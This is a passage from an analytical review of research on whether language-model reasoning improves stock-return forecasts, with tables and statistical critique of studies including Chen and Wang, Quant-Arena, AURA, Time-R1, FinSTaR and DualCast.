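Even with reasoning, GPT-4 probably had a larger squared error than a forecaster who always predicted almost no change. Yu and colleagues numbered the weekly bins from −6 to 5, with U1, a rise of up to 1%, as 0. If moves of less than 5% were spread evenly across the ten middle bins, always answering U1 would give an MSE below GPT-4's 18.7 unless nearly half of all moves exceeded 5%. That many large moves seems unlikely, because one of the two extreme bins would then have contained at least 23% of the outcomes, yet guessing each stock's most common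 past bin was right only 16.4% of the time.

### From a stock's score to a return after costs

Chen and Wang avoid most of these problems by changing only the reasoning effort within each model. They tested DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 100 heavily traded American stocks, on 241 dates in 2024. They mainly compare low effort with the lowest setting each model offers, which is no reasoning for DeepSeek and GPT. Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", which does not guarantee that reasoning is off.

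The numerical input was 16 measures for each stock, such as past returns, volatility and trading volume, each given as a rank among a wider group of 1,000 stocks. The news input was up to three articles per stock, published between the previous day's close and 9 a.m. About 30% of the time, a stock had no article. The masked version removed names, ticker symbols and dates, though this cannot rule out recall.

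The models did not forecast prices. They gave each stock a score q between −1 and 1 for its return over the next five trading days relative to the other stocks, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Chen and Wang combined the two into a signal:

signal = q × (0.5 + 0.5c).

A stock with a score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 has a signal of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. A stock with a score of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9 has a signal of 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, so it ranks higher. Weighting scores by stated confidence may add noise. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) found that when language models classified news, their stated confidence was biased and did little to improve a portfolio, while confidence computed from the models' token probabilities did improve it.

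Each day, the simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest signals and sold short the ten with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. With equal amounts on both sides, the effect of a general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out. The portfolio held each selection for five days, so at any time it contained five overlapping selections.

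Chen and Wang deducted a trading cost of 10 basis points of the amount traded. The portfolios traded between 24% and 31% of their capital a day, which cost them about 2.4 to 3.1 basis points a day, or 6% to 8% of capital over a year. Thirteen of the 18 portfolios lost money after costs. With numerical inputs, for example, DeepSeek's portfolio lost 6.4 basis points a day without reasoning and 0.2 with low reasoning effort. About 0.6 of that 6.2-basis-point difference came from lower trading costs, because the portfolio changed less from day to day when the model reasoned.

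The simulation leaves out two other costs of real trading: large orders move prices, and some shares are hard to borrow. The reasoning was cheap, since all 32,352 model calls in the study, with and without reasoning, cost $415, or about 4 basis points of a $1 million portfolio.

### Nine comparisons and no clear benefit

Before the test, Chen and Wang set 0.25 basis points a day, or about 0.6% a year, as the smallest gain worth having. They would count reasoning as beneficial only if the whole 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was above that threshold. The table shows the change in daily return, in basis points, from the lowest setting to low effort. The last column gives the smallest true effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

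| Model | Input | Change | 95% interval | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | numbers | +6.2 | −7.2 to 19.6 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | news with names | +0.4 | −9.0 to 9.8 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | masked news | +1.4 | −6.8 to 9.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | numbers | +3.5 | −2.5 to 9.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | news with names | −0.6 | −5.9 to 4.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | masked news | +0.0 | −4.3 to 4.4 | 6.2 |
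| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | numbers | +0.8 | −6.2 to 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | news with names | −0.1 | −8.1 to 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | masked news | −1.1 | −8.4 to 6.2 | 10.4 |

None of the nine comparisons met the rule, and every interval includes zero. The largest estimate, for DeepSeek with numbers, depends heavily on the period. It was −10.0 basis points a day in the first half of 2024 and +20.7 in the second.

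The GPT comparison is a weak test of reasoning because GPT hardly reasoned. It used a total of 371,323 reasoning tokens. Half of its 8,088 calls used the low setting, which works out to about 92 tokens per batch of 25 stocks, or fewer than four per stock. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 tokens per batch across its three reasoning levels, so the label "low" covers very different amounts of reasoning.

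### How much data a useful gain would need

The intervals are wide because returns are noisy. For DeepSeek with numbers, the interval extends about 13.4 basis points either side of the estimate, after 241 days of returns. The width of such an interval normally shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so after n days the half-width would be

13.4 × √(241 / n).

Reducing this from 13.4 points to the 0.25-point threshold would require 241 × (13.4 / 0.25)², or about 690,000, trading days, which is more than 2,700 years. Even the narrowest interval, for GPT with masked news, would require about 72,500 days, or nearly 290 years.

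Even those figures understate the number of days needed, because if the true gain were exactly 0.25 basis points and the half-width were also 0.25, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. The DeepSeek comparison would need about 1.4 million days to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

Failing to detect a benefit therefore does not show that reasoning has no effect. If reasoning added 5 basis points a day to DeepSeek's portfolio, or more than 12% a year, a test of this size would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it, even though investors would value such a gain highly. To show that reasoning makes no practical difference, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.25 and +0.25, and none of the nine comes close. Chen and Wang do not claim that the effect is zero either. They recommend leaving reasoning at its lowest setting because its cost is certain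 and its benefit is not.

Averaging the nine estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, narrows the range somewhat and gives +0.6 basis points a day. If the nine were independent, the interval for this average would run from −1.6 to +2.9. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the comparisons share the same days and stocks, but an average gain of 10 basis points a day looks unlikely.

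Using the information coefficient as the outcome measure might also reveal a small improvement in the forecasts with fewer days of data. It uses all 100 stocks on each date, whereas the portfolio uses only 20 and does not reflect how well the model ranked the rest.

### Running the same test three times

Chen and Wang also gave each model the same inputs three times on 48 of the dates, to see whether the effect of reasoning was stable. These are the results for masked news, in basis points a day:

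| Model | Three runs | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | −7.5, −9.3, −10.2 | −9.016 | −16.248 to −1.784 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +5.8, −6.7, −2.4 | −1.1 | −5.2 to 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +1.8, +7.9, −0.6 | +3.0 | −3.4 to 9.4 |

Reasoning appeared to improve returns in GPT's first run and to reduce them in its second. The scores themselves were fairly stable. GPT's rankings on masked news had a correlation of about 0.9 between runs, but two runs shared only 57% or 58% of the selected stocks. Small changes in score near the cut-off replace one stock with another whose return may be very different.

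Reasoning made Gemini's answers less consistent. When reasoning effort rose from minimal to low, the correlation between runs on masked news fell from 0.82 to 0.67. Averaging the three runs' signals before choosing stocks, a form of self-consistency, did not make reasoning clearly helpful for either GPT or Gemini.

DeepSeek's loss of 9.016 basis points a day is the only low-effort result that Chen and Wang classify as harm. The result is consistent across all three runs, and the interval is also below zero when computed in two other ways. But the runs cover the same 68 days of returns, so the result may not hold in other periods.

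Other estimates for DeepSeek on masked news are positive. One of the three runs comes from the full-year test, where the estimated effect over all 241 days was +1.4. When Chen and Wang traded 20 stocks on each side instead of ten, the full-year effect rose to +5.8, with an interval from 0.6 to 10.9. This was the only one of the 36 combinations of model, input and portfolio size they tried that met their rule for a benefit, and it was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The harmful result also loses significance after a correction for the nine repeated comparisons of this kind, which raises the p-value implied by its interval from about 0.015 to about 0.13.

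DeepSeek's higher reasoning settings didn't help on the 48 dates either. With low, high and maximum effort, its average return was 0.5 to 9.0 basis points a day lower than with no reasoning, across all three kinds of input. More effort sometimes narrowed the gap. On news with company names, the gap was 8.7 points with high effort and 4.1 with maximum effort.

### A test that changes the model as well

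*When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) compared language models' forecasts of next-day returns for large Indian companies. It used gpt-4o-mini for the direct forecasts and gpt-5, with a budget of 512 reasoning tokens, for the reasoned ones. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so the result cannot show what effect reasoning had.

Sodha also tested two conventional methods on the same price and volume data: ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table gives each method's Sharpe ratio after trading costs. This ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, so a higher value means more return for the same volatility. A broad stock index typically has an annual Sharpe ratio of around 0.5.

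| Method | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.156 |
| gpt-4o-mini, rescaled | 1.471 |
| Random forest | 0.476 |
| gpt-5, rescaled and blended for stability | −0.426 |
| gpt-5, rescaled | −5.667 |

A ratio above 4 is implausibly high for a linear model with public price data, which casts some doubt on the whole simulation. The −5.667 is also strange, because random stock picks don't lose money that reliably. Most of that loss probably came from the cost of replacing stocks every day, but we can't check this because Sodha did not record how much each model traded.

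The gpt-5 rankings got worse as the number of stocks rose from 5 to 36, while those from gpt-4o-mini changed little. Sodha takes this as a sign that the reasoning budget must grow with the size of the problem. With 36 stocks, the 512-token budget allowed about 14 tokens per stock, so gpt-5 had little room to reason about any of them. Sodha did not test a larger budget.

Sodha's text gives conflicting accounts of the forecast errors. One passage says that the language models rarely beat ridge regression, and another says that they had small but significant reductions in MSE. The test results seem to show instead that the language models did significantly worse. All 20 comparisons between a language model and ridge regression are significant at the 1% level with a positive sign, which by the usual convention means that the language model had the larger error.

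The rescaling also makes a reduction in MSE very unlikely. Sodha stretched the rescaled forecasts until they varied as much as actual returns. Let σ be the standard deviation of both, let c be the correlation between them, and let both have a mean of zero. Then

MSE = σ² + σ² − 2cσ² = 2σ²(1 − c).

A forecast of zero for every stock has an MSE of σ². The stretched forecasts have a lower MSE only if c is above 0.5, which is far above any realistic correlation for next-day returns. With a correlation of 0.05, their MSE would be 1.9σ². Sodha also trimmed the most extreme forecasts, which would lower this figure a little.

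No method's rankings were significantly better than those of ridge regression, with p-values between 0.51 and 0.74. The safest conclusion is that gpt-5 with a small reasoning budget did badly in this simulation, but the reasoning may have had little to do with it.

### Trading decisions, confidence and human corrections

Theo Sitjar's *Reasoning Into Confidence* (2026) tested a single simulated trader of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, with and without a chain-of-thought scaffold, a set of reasoning steps inside each trading decision. According to Chen and Wang, the scaffold brought no overall improvement in trading performance or calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts are right.

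Calibration matters because traders often bet more when they are more confident. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems that use language models, describes a similar test called KalshiBench. The test uses prediction-market questions whose answers became known after the models' training ended. Every model was overconfident, extra reasoning made calibration worse, and only one model did better than a forecast from base rates.

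Reasoning also takes time. In *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and the speed of the market in a trading simulator. According to Chen and Wang, the experiment showed a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the delay before each one.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on the 35 companies in Spain's main stock index. They collected the models' scores for the stocks each month from April 2025 to January 2026, before anyone knew the outcomes, which avoids most look-ahead bias. Each month, they simulated buying the five stocks with the highest scores and short selling the five with the lowest.

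The researchers used three styles of prompt. The first was a simple question about which stocks would beat the market. The second was a structured prompt that listed 12 financial measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio and recent news sentiment, with instructions for weighting them. In the third, which they call chain of thought, people reviewed the answers to the structured prompt and had the models correct the mistakes.

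| Prompt style | Average monthly return above the index | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured, with human corrections | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The last row therefore does not test a chain-of-thought prompt in the sense other studies use. The models made many errors that people had to correct. One gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct total was 0.56, and others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk say that the gain cannot be credited to the models' reasoning alone.

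The corrections could also continue after the first trading day of the month, when the reviewers could already see some price movements. Their rules allowed them to use only earlier information, but such knowledge is hard to ignore completely.

The comparison between the simple and structured prompts involves no human corrections. It suggests that a fixed method of analysis may help, although the structured prompt also told the models which information to look for. With only ten months of returns, the 0.8-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The share of stocks whose direction the models predicted correctly even fell slightly after the corrections. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk do not mention trading costs, which would lower all three returns.

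### Effort settings in the strongest current models

In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning effort of nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model wrote a program that scored 3,042 Chinese stocks every day, rather than forecasting returns itself. The program then ran on data from 2024. In one version of the test, the model could try up to five programs on data from 2022 and 2023 before choosing one. In the other, it had a single attempt without feedback.

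Qian and colleagues conclude that higher effort does not reliably improve the result. Six of the nine models got their best overall score at a setting below their highest when they had feedback, and eight did without it. The overall score depends mostly on the portfolio's return, but they also report the information coefficient, which is closer to a measure of forecast accuracy. This table compares each model's lowest and highest settings on both measures for 2024.

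| Model (lowest → highest setting) | Information coefficient, with feedback | Without feedback | Annual return, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low → max) | 0.056 → 0.082 | −0.010 → 0.007 | 2.3% → 11.2% | −11.2% → −18.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol (low → max) | −0.020 → 0.018 | −0.014 → −0.018 | 1.4% → 8.1% | −7.6% → −23.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (none → max) | −0.042 → 0.026 | −0.010 → −0.009 | 2.4% → 8.4% | 9.5% → −32.3% |
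| Claude Opus 5.5 (low → max) | 0.035 → 0.030 | −0.011 → 0.046 | −29.4% → −4.0% | −4.5% → −3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (low → max) | −0.009 → 0.045 | −0.007 → 0.018 | −9.5% → −12.2% | 1.1% → −14.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low → high) | 0.037 → 0.022 | 0.005 → −0.003 | −6.2% → −19.1% | −12.1% → −5.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (high → max) | 0.018 → 0.046 | −0.023 → 0.022 | −8.6% → −7.8% | −4.2% → −15.4% |
| Kimi K3 (low → max) | 0.027 → 0.041 | 0.000 → 0.016 | −8.5% → −25.6% | −13.4% → −20.3% |
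| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (none → max) | −0.022 → 0.037 | −0.015 → −0.008 | −24.1% → −11.0% | −34.1% → −11.9% |

The information coefficient rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average change across all 18 was an increase of about 0.02. The return rose in only nine. If reasoning effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, 14 or more rises would happen about 1.5% of the time. But the comparisons all cover the same market year, and each figure comes from a single run, so this is only moderate evidence that reasoning improved the rankings.

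Only GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a setting with no reasoning. With feedback, that setting had the lowest information coefficient of any effort level for both models. Without feedback, it was the lowest for DeepSeek and tied for the lowest for Terra.

The portfolio held only the 75 highest-ranked stocks, which partly explains why better rankings did not lead to better returns. In the best runs of six of the nine models, the stocks with the best returns were in the second or third tenth of the ranking, and returns fell towards the top. Across all 38 runs with feedback, the information coefficient and the return were almost uncorrelated. Chen and Wang's portfolios also depend on the extremes of a ranking, so a similar improvement in their rankings might not have shown up in their returns.

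Some of the higher returns came largely from holding cash rather than from choosing stocks. At its two highest settings, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that held only cash on 70% to 75% of days, which avoided most of a sharp fall in early 2024. All returns are after trading costs, including an estimate of how far each portfolio's own orders would move prices. Of the 38 runs with feedback, only one, by GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, beat the market, returning 18.4% against the market's 17.1%.

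### Finding the news behind a market jump

Reasoning made a much larger difference in a task that involved reading news about past price moves. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (He, 2026) used an open Qwen model that can run with or without reasoning. For each sudden jump in the American market, the model read news from the same few minutes and picked the story that had caused the jump. It then sorted the causes into topics such as economic data and government policy.

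The model named a cause for 97.2% of the jumps with reasoning and 69.7% without. Picking the stories took more than two hours with reasoning and eight minutes without. A statistical method then measured how much investors had earned for bearing each kind of risk, and each December it chose one portfolio to hold for the next year. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.95 using the labels made with reasoning and 0.39 using those made without it. The market's was 0.53.

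Some jumps may have no cause in the news, so naming more causes does not necessarily mean naming the right ones. The portfolio results cover about 14 years, which gives each Sharpe ratio a standard error of roughly 0.27, and they depend on one choice a year. Still, the model and the instructions stayed the same, so this is better evidence for reasoning than a comparison between gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5. The benefit may depend on having many possible explanations to weigh. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) reports evidence that more reasoning does not always improve decisions on the simpler task of judging whether financial text is positive or negative.

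## Models trained to reason before they forecast

General-purpose reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason largely by solving mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check. Since 2025, researchers have used similar training for forecasting. The trained models usually have lower errors than the original models. But training can also teach a model how large price moves tend to be, which data to look up, or how to correct another model's forecast, and any of these could lower the error without improving the reasoning.

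### Training by outcome

To train a model by outcome, researchers use past dates for which they already know what happened next. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with a reasoning trace and a forecast. A program scores the forecasts, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each answer in the group gets an advantage:

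advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model forecasts the sixth close of the invented share four times, as 102.5, 104, 102.2 and 103.5, and the share closes at 103. If the score is minus the squared error, the four scores are −0.25, −1, −0.64 and −0.25, and the advantages are about +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. Training raises the probability of the first and last answers and lowers that of the other two.

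The advantage applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning trace. If the share had happened to close at 104, training would have reinforced the argument that its price alternates, however weak that argument was. Luck averages out over many examples, but only slowly when returns are as noisy as those of stocks. The score depends only on the forecast, so a model can learn to forecast better even if its reasoning trace has no effect on the number.

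### Time-R1: learning from rewritten explanations

*Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* describes Time-R1, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained in two stages. In the first stage, the model imitated 3,000 worked examples. To make them, the developers had DeepSeek-R1 forecast past series and kept its best attempt at each. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 the reasoning from that attempt and the true future values, and had it rewrite the reasoning to reach the correct answer.

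The second stage was reinforcement learning. The main reward for accuracy was

reward = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × MSE))),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0.24 for an MSE of 1 on rescaled data, and close to 0 for a very bad forecast. The developers also split each forecast into a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern and scored the two parts separately. Smaller rewards went to forecasts that placed peaks and troughs near the real ones and had the right number of values. For each question, the model wrote 48 answers, and the developers trained it on a selection of 16, with more weight on the best.

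Some of these rewards are a poor fit for share prices. The formula for peaks rewards each real peak that the forecast matches but doesn't penalize extra ones. A flat line at today's price is also hard to beat as a forecast of a share price, yet the developers regard flat forecasts as a "safe" habit that training should discourage.

Time-R1 had the lowest MSE on six of nine datasets. On five of them, its margin over the next-best method was less than 2.5%. On the sixth, daily exchange rates, its absolute error was about 12% below the next best. This is its most interesting financial result, but the data run from 1990 to 2016, so Qwen may have been trained on them, and the comparison did not include a no-change forecast. On NASDAQ stock data, Time-R1's MSE was 0.0007, the same as six other methods, including DLinear, a simple linear model, and two methods had a slightly lower absolute error.

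The developers also tested the model with parts of its training removed. Without reinforcement learning, the MSE more than doubled on all three datasets tested. On two electricity datasets, the model trained only to imitate the rewritten explanations did much worse than DeepSeek-R1, which had written them (13.2 against 6.7, and 12.6 against 7.0). DeepSeek-R1 had access to the outcomes when it rewrote those explanations, and copying their style doesn't give a model that information. Skipping the imitation stage raised the error by only 8% to 21%.

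Most of Time-R1's improvement therefore came from training on scored forecasts. The written reasoning seems to have contributed much less, since a version trained to forecast without it made errors only 3% to 7% larger.

### AURA: training on stock returns

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, a team mostly from Princeton University trained models to investigate a stock before forecasting its return. They built a test environment called BETA, with 500 large American stocks and about 2.1 million news articles. For each task, the model gets a stock, a past date and a horizon of 1 to 126 trading days. It can use 11 tools to look up prices, indicators, rankings and news from before that date, then submits one forecast.

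BETA scores a forecast p against the actual return y. If the direction is wrong, or the forecast is zero, the score is 0. Otherwise,

score = 100 × 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|).

If a stock rises 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 100 × 6 / 8 = 75, a forecast of +0.5% scores 18, and a forecast of −1% scores 0.

The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on tasks from 2011 to 2023. The models first learned to imitate investigations by a teacher model that knew the outcomes. The team had removed 789 of the 4,420 examples because they revealed future information or contained unsound reasoning. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on the BETA score and tested the resulting models, called AURA, on 396 tasks from May 2025 to June 2026.

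| Model | Direction correct | Agreement in size when direction is correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, trained | 78.3% | 69.8 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 64.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4% | 60.4 | 48.0 |
| 8B, trained | 72.1% | 65.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2% | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| Momentum rule | 60.0% | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| 30B, untrained | 67.9% | 40.3 | 27.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 65.1% | 36.8 | 24.0 |

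Both trained models beat the momentum rule, which forecasts from the recent price trend, and the larger one also beat the three frontier models. The team calculated that improvements in the size of the forecasts account for 84.5% of the smaller model's gain and 79% of the larger one's.

### Why the score favours bold forecasts

Before training, the models forecast much smaller moves than actually occurred. The median ratio of forecast to actual move was 0.14 for the 8B model and 0.18 for the 30B model. Training raised these ratios to 0.79 and 0.86. The frontier models' ratios were between 0.37 and 0.44.

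When the direction is uncertain, small forecasts do better on squared error, but large ones do better on the BETA score. Suppose a stock is certain to move by 5% and has a 55% chance of rising. A forecast of +0.5%, the average outcome, has the lowest expected squared error, 24.75, but its expected BETA score is only 0.55 × 18, or about 10. A forecast of +5% has an expected squared error of 45 and an expected BETA score of 55. The team did not report the mean squared error, which might have ranked the frontier models higher.

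Training did more than make every forecast larger. When the team multiplied all of the untrained 8B model's forecasts by the best single constant, its score rose from 24.0 to 31.6. With a separate constant for each horizon, it rose to 34.2, well below the trained model's 47.0. Training also raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual move sizes from 0.06 to 0.31, so the model had learned something about which stocks would move a lot. That is useful but easier than predicting direction, because volatile stocks tend to stay volatile.

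The models also became less optimistic after training. The untrained models predicted a gain in 72% to 76% of tasks, and the trained models did so in 55% and 54%. The frontier models predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of tasks, while only 51% of the actual returns were positive.

### What happens without the screening

Forecasting the direction of stock returns correctly about 80% of the time would be extraordinary, but these were not ordinary tasks. The team kept a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed, and it used the actual outcome to decide this. A stock that fell after good news would probably have failed the screening. In the final test period, from March to June 2026, only 130 of 412 candidate tasks passed. The team also tested six systems on all 412:

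| System | Score on all 412 tasks | Score on the 130 selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, trained | 35.17 | 54.23 |
| Momentum rule | 28.33 | 42.48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.55 | 38.61 |
| 8B, trained | 25.91 | 46.52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.25 | 36.17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.27 | 28.09 |

The trained 30B model still leads, but the trained 8B model falls below momentum. These averages imply that on the 282 rejected tasks, the 30B model scored about 26, momentum about 22 and the 8B model about 16. The 30B model's advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on the screening. The team did not simulate a portfolio, so it is unknown whether an investor could profit from that advantage.

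### Evidence, interpretation and reasoning in AURA

The team did not test AURA with its reasoning turned off. The closest experiment separated the search for evidence from the final forecast in the 8B model:

| Who gathered the evidence | Who made the forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 23.1 |
| Trained model | Untrained model | 31.2 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 44.6 |
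| Trained model, keeping its written reasoning | Trained model | 47.0 |

In the first three rows, the forecasting model received the data from the search but not the reasoning written during it. Better evidence added 8 points, and better use of that evidence added 13. Keeping the written reasoning added only 2.5 points, but that isn't the full effect of reasoning, because the team does not report stopping the model from reasoning again before its final forecast.

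Tools account for some of the gain too. Long investigations filled the model's context window, so the team gave it a tool for replacing parts of its history with a summary. The trained 8B model's score fell from 47.0 to 42.1 without that tool, and to 44.3 without news.

### FinSTaR: describing the present and choosing a future

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *FinSTaR*, trained versions of their models with and without reasoning on the same examples. The models learned only by imitation. They used 120 days of closing prices to answer multiple-choice questions about stocks and made no numerical forecasts.

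Four types of question concern the present, such as how far a stock has fallen from its peak. The prices determine the answer, so a program did the calculation and wrote it out as the example reasoning. If the peak is 170.39 and the latest price is 162.65, the fall is 4.5%, which is in the 3% to 10% class. The other six types concern the next 10 or 20 days. For these, the example reasoning consists of a few calculations, followed by a base case, an adverse case and a favourable case, and then the answer that most of the cases support.

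Lee and colleagues tried this on two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and TimeOmni-1, a version of Qwen that other researchers had already trained to reason about time series. On questions about the present, reasoning raised accuracy from 57.0% to 67.7% for Qwen and from 54.3% to 95.0% for TimeOmni-1. On questions about the future, it raised TimeOmni-1's accuracy from 56.9% to 68.2% but lowered Qwen's from 56.1% to 51.1%. Lee and colleagues think a model needs earlier training on time series before it can write useful scenarios. Two starting models are too few to establish that, but the result shows that adding reasoning to the training examples can make predictions worse.

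The table gives TimeOmni-1's accuracy on each question about the future. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of 12 numerical forecasting methods. Lee and colleagues converted these methods' price forecasts into answers.

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Best numerical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a sudden move persist or reverse? | 49.0% | 57.2% | 54.1% |
| Will the price break through a key level? | 56.3% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
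| Will a fallen stock recover? | 66.8% | 74.4% | 64.9% |
| Will volatility rise or fall? | 69.1% | 79.5% | 69.5% |
| Which of two stocks will do better? | 46.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| Will the gap between two prices narrow? | 54.6% | 65.8% | 59.0% |

The largest gain is on key price levels, but a neural network that writes no text did just as well there. Volatility tends to return to its usual level, so a simple rule might predict it well, though Lee and colleagues did not test one. The question most relevant to an investor choosing stocks is which of two will do better. Accuracy on that question was 51.5%, which is within one standard error of chance given about 1,000 test questions.

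The scenarios involve less weighing of possibilities than their names suggest. Lee and colleagues wrote a separate set of templates for each correct answer. In their examples, the base case and the favourable case support that answer and the adverse case opposes it, so the vote is two to one for whatever the base case predicts. Once a model has learned this pattern, the base case it writes in effect determines its answer. Using scenarios instead of ordinary step-by-step examples raised average accuracy on the future questions from 65.2% to 68.2%, and nearly all of the gain came from questions about volatility and sudden moves.

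### Verbal Technical Analysis: three numbers from a written analysis

A system can also combine a language model with a separate numerical model that makes the final forecast. *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (Koa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Verbal Technical Analysis. Technical analysis means predicting prices from patterns in past prices and trading volume. The language model receives ten days of data, along with indicators such as moving averages, and writes an analysis and a forecast for the next ten days. Koa and colleagues trained it with a reward that rises as the squared error falls. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained it to imitate the tenth of its own answers with the lowest errors.

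The system then takes the highest, lowest and average price from the language model's forecast and passes these three numbers to the numerical model. The written analysis itself never reaches the numerical model. The final forecast is

N + 0.1 × (C − N),

where N is the numerical model's own forecast and C is its forecast after it receives the three numbers. If N is 102 and C is 104, the final forecast is 102.2.

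Koa and colleagues tried three language models. The table gives the MSE on a set of 88 American stocks.

| Language model | Its own forecast, before training | Its own forecast, after training | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1482 | 0.0955 | 0.0667 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1707 | 0.0832 | 0.0672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0949 | 0.0686 | 0.0659 |

Training greatly improved the language models' own forecasts. But the full system's final error was almost the same with either model, even though Llama's own error after training was 39% higher than the larger Qwen model's. Most of the system's accuracy must therefore come from the numerical model. That model follows the design of CALF, one of the systems in which Tan and colleagues found that the language-model layers added little. CALF alone had an MSE of 0.0674 on these stocks, so the best version of the full system was about 2% better.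 Across all four stock datasets, it was 4.6% better. Some of this small gain could come simply from combining two forecasts with different errors.

Koa and colleagues had 25 people from the finance industry rate the system's explanations without knowing which model had written them. The explanations averaged 4.04 out of 5 for depth, compared with 2.20 for DeepSeek-R1's. These ratings measure the quality of the text, not its effect on the forecast.

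### DualCast: revising a weak first forecast

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DualCast*, used one language model, Qwen3-8B, both to reason and to forecast. They added about 4,100 tokens to its vocabulary, each standing for a pattern or scale of price movement. In fast mode, the model forecasts by continuing a sequence of these tokens, without writing any text. In slow mode, it reads the fast forecast and recent news, writes a short reasoning trace, and revises the forecast. It learned to revise first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded improving on the fast forecast.

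Zhao and colleagues measured the average error as a percentage of the actual price. These are the results for the longest horizon, 64 steps ahead, with Chronos-2, a numerical forecasting model, for comparison:

| Series | Fast forecast | Revision after imitation | Revision after reinforcement learning | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American stocks, 5-minute | 2.05 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.07 |
| American stocks, daily | 15.26 | 14.03 | 9.80 | 11.12 |
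| Chinese stocks, daily | 18.06 | 12.43 | 9.19 | 9.50 |
| American petrol prices, weekly | 24.48 | 14.24 | 13.30 | 13.56 |

The revisions cut the error by more than a third on the daily and weekly series, but the fast forecasts for those series were far worse than Chronos-2's. At 16 steps, Chronos-2 still had a lower error than the revised forecasts for Chinese stocks (5.84 against 7.08) and petrol prices (7.11 against 7.38).

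News explains little of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, the 64-step error for daily American stocks rose only from 10.56 to 10.64 on a matched set of dates, and the error for Chinese stocks rose from 9.77 to 10.04. Even with news, the revised forecasts had the right direction only 48% to 55% of the time. The model may mostly have learned to shrink forecasts that were too extreme. In one example, the fast forecast for a Chinese technology company was a 27.6% rise. After reading that the controlling shareholder planned to sell shares, the model revised this to a 3.0% fall, and the stock actually fell 6.4%. A forecast of no change would also have been much closer than the fast forecast.

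Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to revise forecasts without writing a trace, so they could not tell whether the reasoning contributed. Writing the trace increased the time per forecast from 0.37 to 5.85 seconds.

### TimeOmni-o1: reasoning about events

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, did run that kind of comparison. Their system, which is unrelated to FinSTaR's starting model despite the similar name, joins Chronos-2 to the language model Qwen3.5-9B. It makes a forecast in four steps:

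1. Chronos-2 converts the past values into a compact form that the language model can use.
2. The language model reads this along with a description of an event, such as a heatwave or a piece of market news.
3. It writes a reasoning trace that ends with an instruction, which states when the event should affect the series, in which direction, and roughly how strongly.
4. The language model's internal representation of all this goes back into Chronos-2, which produces the forecast as a distribution.

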